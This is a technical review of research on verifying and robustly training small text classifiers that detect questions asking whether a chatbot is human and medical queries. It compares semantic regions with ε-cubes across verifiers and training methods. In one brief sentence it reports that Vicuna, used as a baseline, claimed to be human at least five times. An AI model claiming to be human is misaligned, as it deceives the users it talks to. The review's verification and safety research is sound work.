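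The first verifier was ERAN, an incomplete tool based on the linear bounds of DeepPoly. All figures are percentages.

| Regions | R-U-A-Robot: verifiability | R-U-A-Robot: generalisability | Medical: verifiability | Medical: generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| ε-cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00 | 38.47 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| Whole class, shrunk | 0.00 | 50.91 | 0.00 | 37.13 |

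These figures come from the paper's tables. The running text gives verifiability of up to 99.60 per cent for the small cubes, which appears in the tables for a network with robustness training. The text also gives generalisability of up to 48 per cent for the larger cubes, which the tables do not support.

ERAN proved nearly all the small medical cubes, but only ten of the 11,209 new sentences fell inside any of them. Unless some cubes overlapped, at least 979 of the 989 cubes contained no new sentence. The small R-U-A-Robot cubes contained 2,821 new sentences, about one per cube, but some of these may be identical to the original sentences, because an alteration such as swapping the two t's in "better" changes nothing.

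At the other extreme, the whole-class box contains about half of the new R-U-A-Robot sentences but was not verified. Each dataset has only one such box, so its verifiability can only be 0 or 100 per cent. Clustering helped very little. With 50 clusters, ERAN proved none of the boxes. With 250, it proved 0.41 per cent of them for R-U-A-Robot (about one box) and 4.08 per cent for Medical (about ten).

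A similar trade-off appears inside a language model. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word draws on each other word. They tested whether the word that receives the most attention stays the same throughout a region. In BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, it always did in cubes with ε = 0.002 for both heads they compared. In regions built from sets of five paraphrases, it stayed the same in 43 to 57 per cent of cases for one head and 0 to 57 per cent for the other, depending on the set.

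The cubes were too small to reveal any difference between the heads. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the closest vectors for two different tokens (words or pieces of words) in BERT-tiny are 0.030 apart. That distance is 15 times the ε of 0.002 and 30 times the smaller ε of 0.001 that they also used, so replacing any token takes a text out of the cube.

### Semantic regions on the same classifier

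Casadio and colleagues then ran ERAN and the complete verifier Marabou on semantic regions without retraining the network. The table shows verifiability as a percentage and includes the larger ε-cubes for comparison.

| Regions | R-U-A-Robot, ERAN | R-U-A-Robot, Marabou | Medical, ERAN | Medical, Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 5.00 | 37.96 |
| All character changes | 0.87 | 4.88 | 39.71 | 64.03 |
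| Deleted characters | 1.62 | 4.35 | 39.62 | 64.15 |
| Inserted characters | 2.63 | 9.72 | 44.66 | 64.65 |
| Repeated characters | 1.66 | 9.46 | 48.71 | 66.83 |
| Replaced characters | 0.94 | 5.65 | 37.49 | 64.75 |
| Swapped characters | 2.07 | 8.07 | 42.60 | 64.36 |
| Word changes | 1.80 | 11.69 | – | – |
| Polyjuice | – | – | 50.09 | 61.57 |

Every kind of semantic region was more verifiable than the cubes with both verifiers, but the size of the advantage depended heavily on the verifier. On Medical, ERAN proved ten times as many Polyjuice regions as cubes, while Marabou proved 1.6 times as many. Most of the gap under ERAN came from its loose bounds, which failed on many cubes that Marabou could prove. The ranking of the alterations also depended on the verifier. On Medical, Polyjuice regions were the most verifiable semantic regions with ERAN and the least verifiable with Marabou.

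Even Marabou left 88 per cent of the word-change regions for R-U-A-Robot unproved. The dataset contains many negative sentences that its creators worded like positive ones, so the border between the classes probably runs close to many of the regions. Medical queries, by contrast, are easier to tell apart from posts on other subjects.

To test generalisability, the team compared how many new sentences fell inside the most promising semantic regions and inside the cubes. Word-change regions contained 47.67 per cent of the new R-U-A-Robot sentences, against 38.47 per cent for cubes with ε = 0.05. Polyjuice regions contained 28.74 per cent of the new medical sentences, against 28.49 per cent for cubes.

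Multiplying verifiability by generalisability gives a rough estimate of the percentage of new sentences with a guarantee, assuming the proved regions contain a proportional share of the new sentences. For R-U-A-Robot this is 5.6 per cent with word-change regions, 0.7 per cent with the larger cubes and 1.7 per cent with the small ones. For Medical it is 17.7 per cent with Polyjuice, 10.8 per cent with the larger cubes and 0.1 per cent with the small ones. The figures for the small cubes use ERAN and the others use Marabou. The semantic regions have the highest estimates on both datasets. But proved regions may well be smaller than unproved ones and contain fewer new sentences than this assumes.

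### Shape or size?

Casadio and colleagues conclude that a region's shape matters as well as its volume, and that regions built from altered sentences have a better shape. The evidence is stronger for verifiability than for generalisability.

On R-U-A-Robot, the word-change regions have 1.28 times the average volume of the larger cubes, yet Marabou proved 11.69 per cent of them, compared with 1.79 per cent of the cubes. On Medical, the regions for all character changes have about three quarters of the cubes' volume, and Marabou proved 64.03 per cent of them, compared with 37.96 per cent of the cubes. Polyjuice regions are about 200 times larger than the cubes and still easier to prove. If the average volume describes a typical region, size alone cannot explain why larger regions are easier to prove.

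The average volume may not reflect the size of a typical region. In 30 dimensions, doubling every side of a box multiplies its volume by about a billion, so a few wide boxes can dominate the average. A single box with sides of 0.15 has a volume of 1.9 × 10⁻²⁵, which would account for almost all of the combined volume implied by the average for the 989 Polyjuice regions. Most of these regions could therefore be smaller than the cubes. The median volume would show whether they are, but the paper's tables give only averages and totals.

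Uneven boxes may also be harder to prove. For example, a 0.1 by 0.1 box and a 0.4 by 0.025 box both have an area of 0.01. If a hidden unit adds the two coordinates, its input varies by up to 0.1 in either direction from its central value over the square and by up to 0.2125 over the long box, so the unit is more likely to be unstable over the long box. If the unit instead gives the first coordinate a weight of 0.1, the variation becomes 0.055 for the square and 0.0325 for the long box. An uneven box is easier to prove than a cube of the same volume only if its long sides lie along directions to which the network is less sensitive.

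Semantic regions may have this property, since a network that classifies the altered sentences correctly cannot be very sensitive to the changes between them. But there may be a simpler explanation. Embeddings vary much more along some of the 30 directions than along others, while a cube has equal sides. A box with sides proportional to the whole dataset's spread in each direction would correct for this without using any altered sentences. If such boxes were as verifiable as semantic regions of the same size, the advantage would come from the general spread of the data, not from the meaning of particular sentences.

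The tables also include only two cube sizes, and one has 10³⁰ times the volume of the other. An ε of 0.01 or 0.02 might give a better balance than either. Casadio and colleagues infer that geometric methods alone cannot resolve the trade-off, but a fair test would compare semantic regions with cubes at the best value of ε.

The medical results on generalisability barely support the claim about shape. Of the 11,209 new sentences, the Polyjuice regions contained 3,222 and the cubes with ε = 0.05 contained 3,194, a difference of 28. A cube with ε = 0.06 has about the same volume as the average Polyjuice region and contains everything the smaller cube does, so its generalisability would be at least 28.49 per cent and could easily exceed that of Polyjuice. The lead of nine percentage points on R-U-A-Robot is more substantial, and the volumes there are nearly equal. Whether that lead is due to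 a better shape depends on where the new sentences came from.

### How new are the new sentences?

The new sentences are further alterations of the original sentences that the regions surround. Six of the 11 kinds of change in the R-U-A-Robot test are the same word changes used to build the word-change regions, which gives these regions an advantage over the cubes.

Some of the test sentences may be exact copies of sentences used to build the boxes. "Are you a robot?" has one verb, so its only past-tense version is "Were you a robot?", which the box already encloses. The same applies to negating the verb and to switching it between singular and plural. If every original had a single verb, these three changes would place about 27 per cent of the test sentences inside the boxes by construction. The true percentage is probably lower, because longer questions have more verbs and more possible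 versions. A breakdown by kind of alteration would help to settle this, but the published totals don't include one.

A simple probability calculation also suggests that 47.67 per cent is surprisingly high. Suppose a box encloses seven sentences, and a new one comes from the same distribution. In any one coordinate, the new value is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to eighth, so it has a 2 in 8 chance of being the smallest or largest and falling outside the box. If the 30 coordinates varied independently, the chance of the sentence falling inside would be 0.75³⁰, or about 0.02 per cent. At least one assumption must be badly wrong. The coordinates may vary together, the sentence may fall inside boxes built around similar originals, or it may repeat a sentence used to build the box. Only the first two would help the boxes cover sentences that real users write.

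The team calls it encouraging that the word-change regions contain nearly half of the new sentences while occupying only about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of the box around the whole dataset. Most of this contrast comes from the number of dimensions. An average region has the volume of a cube with sides of 0.10, and the box around the dataset has the volume of a cube with sides of 0.72. A box one-seventh as wide as another in each of 30 dimensions has less than 10⁻²⁵ of its volume.

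In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only the sentences inside proved regions, which is closer to what a user needs to know. The regions enclosed character changes, word changes and Vicuna's rephrasings together. With the baseline network, Marabou proved 2.56 per cent of these regions for the R-U-A-Robot dataset, and the proved regions contained 2.85 per cent of the test sentences. For the Medical dataset, the figures were 58.71 and 58.82 per cent.

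The test seems to be circular, which would explain why the two percentages are so close. The number of R-U-A-Robot sentences tested, 44,013, equals the sum of the 14,450 character changes, 17,340 word changes and 12,223 rephrasings that the team generated for the positive class. The medical total of 15,530 matches in the same way. If these sentences were used to build the regions, each one lies in a region by construction, so the percentage of sentences inside proved regions will be roughly the percentage of regions proved. In that case, both percentages measure verifiability, and the experiment provides little evidence about unseen sentences.

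Kezins and colleagues used a more independent test for their guardrail classifiers. They drew a box around 9,900 harmful prompts and checked how many of another 100 harmful prompts fell inside. The box contained 83 per cent of these for a classifier based on GPT-2 and 23 per cent for one based on Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model.

The number of coordinates may account for much of the difference. In any one coordinate, a new prompt has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the first 9,900. If the standard GPT-2's 768 coordinates varied independently, about 86 per cent of new prompts would fall inside the box, which is close to the measured figure. The same calculation gives 44 per cent for Llama's 4,096 coordinates, but fewer of its new prompts fell inside the box than that.

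Splitting the prompts into clusters reduced the 83 per cent for GPT-2 to about 61, raised the 23 per cent for Llama to at most 28, and produced no proofs. The part of each classifier that Kezins and colleagues verified is a weighted sum followed by a function that never decreases, so they could compute the lowest score in a box exactly from one corner. Because that score is exact, loose bounds cannot explain the failures.

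A comparable test for chatbot questions would need sentences not derived from the ones used to build the regions. The 370 extra utterances that Gros and colleagues gathered from new participants would be suitable. Embedding the positive ones and counting how many fall inside proved regions would show how often a guarantee applies to a question from a new user.

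## Training classifiers so that their regions can be verified

Ordinary training fitted the baseline classifier to the labels of individual sentences but did not constrain its predictions for the vectors between them. A verifier has to prove the label for those vectors too, so robust training also constrains the classifier's predictions there.

### Searching a region for its worst point

Training minimises a loss L, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct label y. Ideally, robust training would find the point with the highest loss in each region S and adjust the weights to lower the loss there. Finding that point exactly is about as hard as verification, so adversarial training looks for it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the search that verifiers use to find counterexamples. Starting from the embedding of a sentence, it repeats the step

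x(t+1) = proj_S[x(t) + γ · sign(∇L(x(t), y))].

The gradient ∇L shows, for each coordinate, whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and γ sets how far to move. If the step leaves the region, the projection proj_S returns the point to the nearest point inside. For a box, the projection replaces coordinate j with lⱼ if it is below lⱼ and with uⱼ if it is above uⱼ.

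One step size works for an ε-cube because all its sides are equal, but a semantic region may be much wider in some coordinates than in others. Suppose a box is 1 wide in the first coordinate and 0.01 wide in the second. A step of 0.1 always sends the second coordinate to one of its limits, so the search never tries the values in between. A step of 0.001 avoids this, but crossing the first coordinate then takes 1,000 moves. Casadio and colleagues therefore make the step size γ a vector, with a separate value for each coordinate. With steps of 0.1 and 0.001, the search can cross both sides in ten moves.

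### Altered sentences, worst points and whole sets

Data augmentation is simpler. It generates altered sentences once, gives them the original sentence's label, and adds them to the training data before ordinary training. However, this provides labels for only a few points in each region. A word-change region is a box around seven embeddings, and augmentation provides no training examples from the rest of the box, whereas PGD searches it.

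PGD can miss the worst point in a region, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst loss there. Training on interval bounds, as Jia and colleagues did for word substitutions, minimises an upper bound instead. If that upper bound is low enough, it proves that the network classifies every point in the region correctly. But loose intervals can reduce the network's accuracy, because training then has to lower a bound that is far above the true worst loss.

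*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) trains on zonotopes instead of single points. It computes the set of outputs for each input zonotope and trains the network to make that set smaller. Computing a zonotope's volume takes a lot of computation, so the method measures its size by the F-radius, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in its generators. For the hexagon described earlier, with generators (0.6, 0.5), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6), the F-radius is √1.54, or about 1.24. Every box is also a zonotope, so semantic regions could serve as inputs.

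Casadio and colleagues compared PGD with data augmentation but did not train any networks with interval bounds or zonotopes. Interval bounds might have worked well for their classifier because it has only one hidden layer, so the bounds lose precision only at the output.

### The comparison on R-U-A-Robot and Medical

The team kept the baseline architecture and changed only the training. For augmentation, it added five character-level, six word-level or five Polyjuice versions of each positive sentence. For adversarial training, it ran PGD inside the corresponding semantic regions, or inside cubes with ε = 0.05. The table shows test accuracy and the percentage of regions that Marabou verified. The last column covers word-change regions for R-U-A-Robot and Polyjuice regions for Medical.

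| Dataset | Training | Test accuracy | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | All character changes | Word changes or Polyjuice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Ordinary | 93.57 | 1.79 | 4.88 | 11.69 |
| R-U-A-Robot | Augmentation, characters | 93.20 | 0.72 | 8.49 | 13.90 |
| R-U-A-Robot | Augmentation, words | 94.59 | 0.24 | 3.87 | 11.30 |
| R-U-A-Robot | PGD, character regions | 92.51 | 7.37 | 30.41 | 41.93 |
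| R-U-A-Robot | PGD, word regions | 92.37 | 12.17 | 25.82 | 45.12 |
| R-U-A-Robot | PGD, cubes | 92.24 | 18.46 | 21.99 | 41.93 |
| Medical | Ordinary | 94.49 | 37.96 | 64.03 | 61.57 |
| Medical | Augmentation, characters | 93.46 | 1.14 | 37.05 | 49.65 |
| Medical | Augmentation, Polyjuice | 93.19 | 5.77 | 39.00 | 38.22 |
| Medical | PGD, character regions | 95.09 | 51.70 | 77.59 | 76.58 |
| Medical | PGD, Polyjuice regions | 93.49 | 57.45 | 81.94 | 82.24 |
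| Medical | PGD, cubes | 95.04 | 62.57 | 79.32 | 66.22 |

Adversarial training greatly increased verifiability and lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. Among semantic regions, those for repeated characters had the highest percentages verified, at 45.87 per cent on R-U-A-Robot after training on character regions and 83.48 per cent on Medical after training on Polyjuice regions. Some of the remaining regions may also be provable. On the Polyjuice-trained network, α,β-CROWN proved the 88 per cent of Polyjuice regions mentioned earlier, while Marabou proved 82 per cent of the same regions. Both are complete verifiers, so Marabou must have left at least 6 per cent of the regions undecided.

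Augmentation helped a little in some cases on R-U-A-Robot but reduced verifiability for every kind of region on Medical. Adding Polyjuice sentences there even lowered verifiability for Polyjuice regions from 61.57 to 38.22 per cent. Class imbalance does not explain the drop, because the team added altered versions of positive sentences only, which should have made positive answers more common and the positive regions easier to verify. A likelier reason is that the network fitted the extra sentences with sharper changes in its scores between them. Training accuracy on Medical rose from 96 per cent to 98 or 99 while test accuracy fell by about one point, which is consistent with this explanation, but the experiments do not test it.

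### Does training need to know about meaning?

Casadio and colleagues considered whether robust training might help because it adds examples, because it searches for the worst points in a region of any kind, or because semantic regions contain knowledge. They concluded that the third reason was decisive. The augmentation results are evidence against the first, but the results for cubes leave the second largely plausible.

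A cube around an embedding contains no information about how people rephrase a sentence, but training on cubes produced about five-sixths of the gain from Polyjuice training on the six kinds of character region in Medical. On the character regions in R-U-A-Robot, it produced about two-thirds of the gain from character training. When Marabou checked character regions in Medical, it proved 79.32 per cent for the cube-trained network and 77.59 per cent for the network trained on character regions. With ERAN, the cube-trained network had the highest percentage proved on every kind of Medical region, including Polyjuice regions, where it reached 59.76 per cent and the Polyjuice-trained network reached 57.36 per cent.

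The clearest evidence for semantic training comes from verifying Polyjuice regions with Marabou, where it leads cube training by 16 points. But Polyjuice regions are also larger on average than the cubes used in training. Training on cubes with ε = 0.06, which match the average volume of the Polyjuice regions, would help separate the effects of size and meaning. On R-U-A-Robot, each kind of training did best on the kind of region it had used, including cubes. This suggests that a network should train on the same kind of region that the verifier will check, whether or not that region is related to meaning.

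Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance. On the Medical character regions, Polyjuice training leads cube training by 2.62 percentage points, or about 26 of 989 regions. The team repeated its experiments five times but doesn't report how much verifiability varied between runs.

Semantic regions appear to matter more in verification than in training. Multiplying verifiability by generalisability gives a rough estimate of the share of new sentences with a guarantee, with the same reservations as before. For R-U-A-Robot, verifying word regions gives 21.5 per cent after training on word regions and 20.0 per cent after training on cubes. Verifying cubes gives only 7.1 per cent, even after training on cubes. For Medical, verifying Polyjuice regions gives 23.6 per cent after Polyjuice training and 19.0 per cent after cube training, while verifying cubes gives 17.8 per cent.

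### Regions too large for training to help

The team also trained networks on the whole-class box and on the boxes around clusters, and checked them with ERAN. None passed on the whole-class box. With 250 clusters, the best result on Medical was 6.00 per cent, compared with a baseline of 4.08 per cent, and no network improved on the baseline of 0.41 per cent on R-U-A-Robot. Marabou might have proved a few more.

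PGD training cannot resolve conflicting requirements. When a box ends right next to a sentence of the other class, as the shrunken whole-class box does, the ordinary loss and the robust loss push the weights in opposite directions. Small cubes rarely cause this conflict. Training on cubes with ε = 0.005 raised ERAN's success rate on them from 88.67 to 98.22 per cent for R-U-A-Robot and from 97.86 to 99.60 per cent for Medical.

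### The cost in false alarms

All the regions in these experiments require the positive label, so a network that labelled every vector positive would have a verifiability of 100 per cent. A rise in verifiability may therefore mean only that the network has become more likely to label any vector positive.

The later experiment with mixed regions, which included Vicuna's rephrasings, shows how large this effect can be. On R-U-A-Robot, adversarial training raised verifiability from 2.56 to 15.92 per cent. Recall, the percentage of positive test sentences that the network recognises, rose from 91 to 99 per cent on unaltered sentences and from 72 to 95 per cent on altered ones. But precision, the percentage of positive answers that are correct, fell from 96 to 85 per cent. The dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, so these figures imply that the false alarm rate on negative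 test sentences rose from about 4 to 17 per cent.

The effect was much stronger with a larger encoder, a version of Sentence-GPT with 2.7 billion parameters. After adversarial training, recall was 99.8 per cent but precision was only 60 per cent, because the network labelled about two-thirds of the negative sentences positive, yet Marabou still verified less than 12 per cent of the regions. On the Medical dataset with the original encoder, the trade-off was much better. Verifiability rose from 58.71 to 70.61 per cent and recall from 93 to 97 per cent, while precision fell only from 95 to 93 per cent.

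Casadio and colleagues accept some false alarms for the same reason they merged the ambiguous questions into the positive class. Whether 17 per cent is acceptable depends on how many ordinary questions the chatbot would interrupt.

### From a logical property to a training loss

The framework by Flinkow and colleagues can train networks to satisfy more general properties than having one label throughout a box. It combines a box P with a requirement Q on the output. A differentiable logic turns Q into a loss that measures how far the outputs are from satisfying it.

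In DL2, one of these logics, the requirement t ≤ t′ becomes the loss max(0, t − t′). For a two-class text classifier, t is the score of the wrong class and t′ the score of the right one. Scores of 2.0 and 1.5 give a loss of 0.5, while scores of 1.0 and 3.0 meet the requirement and give a loss of zero. Fuzzy logics instead use degrees of truth from 0 to 1. In Gödel logic, for example, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees and "or" takes the larger. These operations allow training on compound requirements, such as the ACAS Xu rule that at least one of four other scores must exceed the score for "clear of conflict".

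For each training example x with label y, the network then minimises

λ · L(x, y) + (1 − λ) · max loss_Q(x′), over all x′ in the box.

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second contains a maximum, which PGD searches for within the box's limits. GradNorm adjusts the balance between the two terms during training. Casadio and colleagues' adversarial training uses the same components, but the box is a semantic region and the requirement is that the classifier assign the correct label.

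Flinkow and colleagues tested the framework on handwritten digits, requiring that no output change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changes by up to 0.3. An ordinary network classified 99.3 per cent of the test images correctly. It satisfied the requirement for 86 per cent of random changes but only 0.5 per cent of those found by PGD. Training with DL2 raised the PGD figure to 92.4 per cent and lowered accuracy to 97.0 per cent. Training with a fuzzy logic instead gave a similar PGD figure but lowered accuracy to 86.3 per cent.

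The hardest requirement for the drone controller was that its output change by no more than 0.3 times the change in its input. The ordinary controller failed every PGD test, while one trained with fuzzy logic passed 94 per cent of them. However, the fuzzy-logic controller's typical error was 18 per cent of the output's range, compared with 3 per cent for the ordinary controller.

These results come from attacks, not proofs. A follow-up paper, *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026), used Marabou to compare the two on images. With ε = 0.2 on handwritten digits, networks trained with four fuzzy logics withstood PGD on 92 to 95 per cent of the test images. Marabou proved none of the cases it checked. At most 0.5 per cent of them timed out, so nearly all had real counterexamples.

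PGD probably missed the counterexamples because the loss in DL2 and the fuzzy logics stops changing once the requirement holds. A search that starts from a correctly classified image then has no gradient to follow, even if a counterexample is close by.

Flinkow and colleagues propose a logic, QLL, whose loss keeps falling below zero as the requirement is met by a wider margin. For two requirements with losses a and b, "and" becomes

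(1/p) · log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ).

With a = −1, b = −3 and p = 1, this gives −0.87, which is close to the larger loss. Both parts still influence the gradient, with weights of 0.88 and 0.12. In the same digit experiment, networks trained with QLL withstood PGD on only 68 per cent of images, but Marabou proved 46 per cent of its cases. The Marabou figure varied greatly between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

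*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) calls a loss sound if a low value guarantees that the network satisfies the property. Whatever the logic, the loss at one point found by PGD cannot give this guarantee for a box, because the search may have missed a worse point. The choice of logic may matter little for a two-class text classifier, since cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, never becomes completely flat.

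### Interval training for texts of any length

Training on bounds avoids the problem of missed points, but its guarantees also depend on which inputs the training covers. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, trained classifiers on IMDB film reviews with interval bounds over synonym boxes like those of Jia and colleagues. Without such training, their networks had no certificates at all under synonym substitution. They used recurrent architectures, including Mamba and a variant of minGRU, which update each number in their internal state by

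hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where aₜ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state survives. They wanted proofs that hold even if a passage precedes the review any number of times, with different synonyms in each copy.

Training on reviews of up to 512 words does not ensure that the bounds stay narrow on longer texts. In these architectures, new information enters with a factor of 1 − aₜ, so a part of the state with aₜ near 1 changes slowly. If aₜ is always 0.9999, uncertainty about the words reaches only about 5 per cent of its eventual size after 512 words. Training can therefore reduce the robust loss by slowing parts of the state, which keeps the bounds narrow on short texts but lets them widen on long ones.

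Xie and Alanwar added a loss term that bounds the result for every number of repetitions of a passage placed before the review, and set a minimum rate at which the state changes. The minGRU variant then classified 83.7 per cent of unaltered reviews correctly, and the proofs covered every number of repetitions for 72.2 per cent of reviews, only 2.8 percentage points fewer than with no preceding passage. Mamba kept 99 per cent of its certificates, but its accuracy fell below 78 per cent in two of three training runs. Because of the minimum rate, the networks' state also contained no detectable trace of a review after 4,096 neutral words had followed it. All the networks were small, with two layers of width 64, and each proof covers repetitions of one particular passage, not every text that could precede the review.

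## Whether a verified region contains only sentences of the right meaning

A proof shows that the network gives the same label to every vector in a region, but not that the label is correct for every sentence in the region. A verified network can therefore misclassify a user's sentence that falls inside the region. When this happens, the specification (the region and its required label) is wrong. Casadio and colleagues consider this more likely for text than in many other areas of verification, and attribute it to two causes.

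### Faulty alterations and faulty encoders

The first reason a verified region can contain sentences of the wrong meaning is that altering a sentence can change its meaning. For example, Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as a question about enjoying conversation. A box drawn around the original and its altered versions therefore contains this rephrasing.

A better encoder would not fix this. If it captured the change of meaning, it would place the rephrasing further from the original. The box would then have to be larger to include the rephrasing, and the extra space could contain more unwanted sentences.

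The second cause is an encoder that places sentences with different meanings close together. "Are you a liar?" and "Are you a robot?" share three of their four words. If their embeddings are close, a box around the robot question may contain the liar question, even though nobody used the liar question to build the box. Checking the alterations would not reveal this, because they may all preserve the original meaning.

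A change of meaning matters here only if it changes the correct label. Vicuna's "How many years will I be contagious?" distorts the original but is still a medical question. The harm depends on which label is verified. In the two datasets, the verified class triggers a cautious response, so a sentence wrongly included in the region leads to a needless disclosure or refusal. If the verified label were "safe", the same mistake would let a dangerous request through, and the proof would guarantee that the classifier labels it "safe".

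### What two annotators found

To find out how often alterations go wrong, Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to compare 290 altered sentences with their originals. For each dataset, the sample had ten examples of each kind of character and word change and 50 Vicuna rephrasings. The annotators scored meaning from 1 (completely different) to 4 (exactly the same) and grammar from 1 to 3, and judged whether the positive label was still correct. Each cell gives the percentages for the first and second annotator.

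| Dataset | Alterations | Pairs | Meaning scored 3 or 4 | Perfect grammar | Label correct | Label incorrect | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Rules | 110 | 86 / 84 | 57 / 8 | 88 / 85 | 1 / 5 | 11 / 10 |
| R-U-A-Robot | Vicuna | 50 | 74 / 76 | 96 / 98 | 78 / 70 | 20 / 24 | 2 / 6 |
| Medical | Rules | 80 | 96 / 80 | 60 / 10 | 90 / 97.5 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 2.5 |
| Medical | Vicuna | 50 | 74 / 70 | 100 / 94 | 88 / 74 | 4 / 0 | 8 / 26 |

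The rules often damage the grammar but seldom change the label. Vicuna writes fluent sentences, but about a fifth of its R-U-A-Robot rephrasings no longer ask whether the system is human. Each mixed region for that dataset encloses about four rephrasings. If one in five is wrong and the errors are independent, about 59 per cent of the regions contain at least one sentence of the wrong class from the start. The share is lower if the errors cluster around certain originals, and 50 pairs is a small sample, but the problem is probably not rare.

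The medical class is broad enough to include even Vicuna's stranger rewrites. Vicuna turned "Where did my period go??" into "I seem to have misplaced my period", and "Hair loss!" into "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!" It also added a claim about low blood sugar to a question about headaches from not eating. Such invented details could matter if the classifier had to grade how serious a query is.

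The annotators often disagreed about individual pairs. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 for identical scores and near 0 when the scores agree no better than chance. Agreement on meaning was moderate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.69. The ICC was 0.43 for grammar and 0.29 for labels. Only one annotator counted spelling mistakes as grammar errors.

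The figure for labels probably makes the disagreement look worse than it was. The ICC compares disagreement with the variation between pairs, which was small because each annotator judged most labels correct. The totals imply that both did so for at least 206 of the 290 pairs. The answers were also coded 1 for "yes", 2 for "no" and 3 for "unsure". If the team used these codes as scores, "yes" against "unsure" counted as a bigger disagreement than "yes" against "no".

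Some of the disagreement reflects real ambiguity about what counts as asking whether a system is human. In one case where both annotators agreed, the original sentence was about a computer with emotions and ended "does that make you a computer or an actual human?", while the altered version ended "does that make it a machine or a person". They rated the two as similar in meaning but judged that the label had changed, because the second asks about computers in general.

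### Filtering by cosine similarity

People cannot read tens of thousands of altered sentences, so the team also tried automatic checks. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The team kept only the altered sentences whose similarity to their originals was above 0.6. The team did this with three encoders: the Sentence-BERT model used so far, which has 22 million parameters, and two versions of Sentence-GPT, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion. The table gives the percentage of altered positive sentences that remained.

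| Encoder | R-U-A-Robot: character | R-U-A-Robot: word | R-U-A-Robot: Vicuna | Medical: character | Medical: word | Medical: Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, 22M | 87.8 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 96.1 | 99.6 | 92.1 |
| Sentence-GPT, 1.3B | 98.1 | 98.7 | 79.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 90.7 |
| Sentence-GPT, 2.7B | 98.0 | 98.7 | 82.0 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 92.6 |

The filter can detect alterations that move the embedding far. With Sentence-BERT, it removed a third of the R-U-A-Robot rephrasings, the group in which the annotators found the most wrong labels. But it removed 12 per cent of the character changes and less than 1 per cent of the word changes, even though changing a word is more likely to alter the meaning than misspelling one. The team did not report how the similarity of the 290 annotated pairs compared with the annotators' scores, so it is unknown whether the filter removed the rephrasings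 with wrong labels.

The filter cannot detect faults in the encoder because it relies on the same encoder. If the encoder places two sentences with different meanings close together, their similarity is high and the filter keeps the altered sentence. The similarity threshold of 0.6 is also loose. For vectors of length 1, it corresponds to a distance of 0.89, while the larger ε-cubes extend only 0.05 from their centre in each coordinate.

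Filtering reduced the regions' average volume by several orders of magnitude and made them easier to verify. With Sentence-BERT and adversarial training, verifiability rose from 15.92 to 21.89 per cent on R-U-A-Robot and from 70.61 to 73.47 per cent on Medical.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE-N, a standard measure of overlap between texts, does not use embeddings. It counts shared words for N = 1, shared pairs of neighbouring words for N = 2, and shared triples for N = 3. Its precision is the proportion of the altered sentence's words (or pairs or triples) that also occur in the original. Its recall is the proportion of the original's that also occur in the altered sentence. Applied to two of Vicuna's versions of "How long will I be contagious?", it gives these scores:

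| Rephrasing | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 precision | ROUGE-2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will I be contagious for long? | 5/6 | 5/6 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| How many years will I be contagious? | 5/7 | 5/6 | 3/6 | 3/5 |

The scores are nearly the same, although only the second version changes the meaning. ROUGE can show how much of the wording survived and whether a rephrasing added or dropped text. It cannot distinguish a harmless new word from one that changes the meaning, and it penalises good paraphrases that use different words. The team also applied ROUGE to parts of speech instead of words, to compare grammatical structure. "Are you a liar?" and "Are you a robot?" are identical by that measure.

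Casadio and colleagues compared the scores before and after cosine filtering, and suggest that the filter removes rephrasings that keep long stretches of the original but add invented content. The published scores cannot support this. For R-U-A-Robot with Sentence-BERT, the average ROUGE-1 recall is 0.281 for all the rephrasings and 0.635 for the 67 per cent that passed the filter. Even if the discarded rephrasings shared no words with their originals, the overall average would be at least 0.67 × 0.635, or about 0.43, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The medical scores have the same problem.

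### Three encoders compared

For a classifier, unlike for ROUGE, precision is the share of its positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of positive sentences it recognises. A footnote in the paper by Casadio and colleagues swaps these definitions. The mistake seems confined to the footnote, because the main text correctly links higher recall to fewer false negatives, and the reported effects of adversarial training fit the usual definitions.

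The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so swapping the two would not affect it. As a baseline, the team tested whether Vicuna itself could recognise the critical questions by instructing it to give them a fixed reply. Its F1 was 55 per cent on R-U-A-Robot and 64 per cent on Medical, excluding the roughly 40 per cent of answers that came back empty because of technical errors. Vicuna claimed to be human at least five times. Small classifiers trained on embeddings did much better than Vicuna.

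| Encoder | R-U-A-Robot: ordinary training | R-U-A-Robot: adversarial | Medical: ordinary training | Medical: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, 22M | 93.4 | 91.3 | 94.2 | 95.3 |
| Sentence-GPT, 1.3B | 91.5 | 77.2 | 90.0 | 89.4 |
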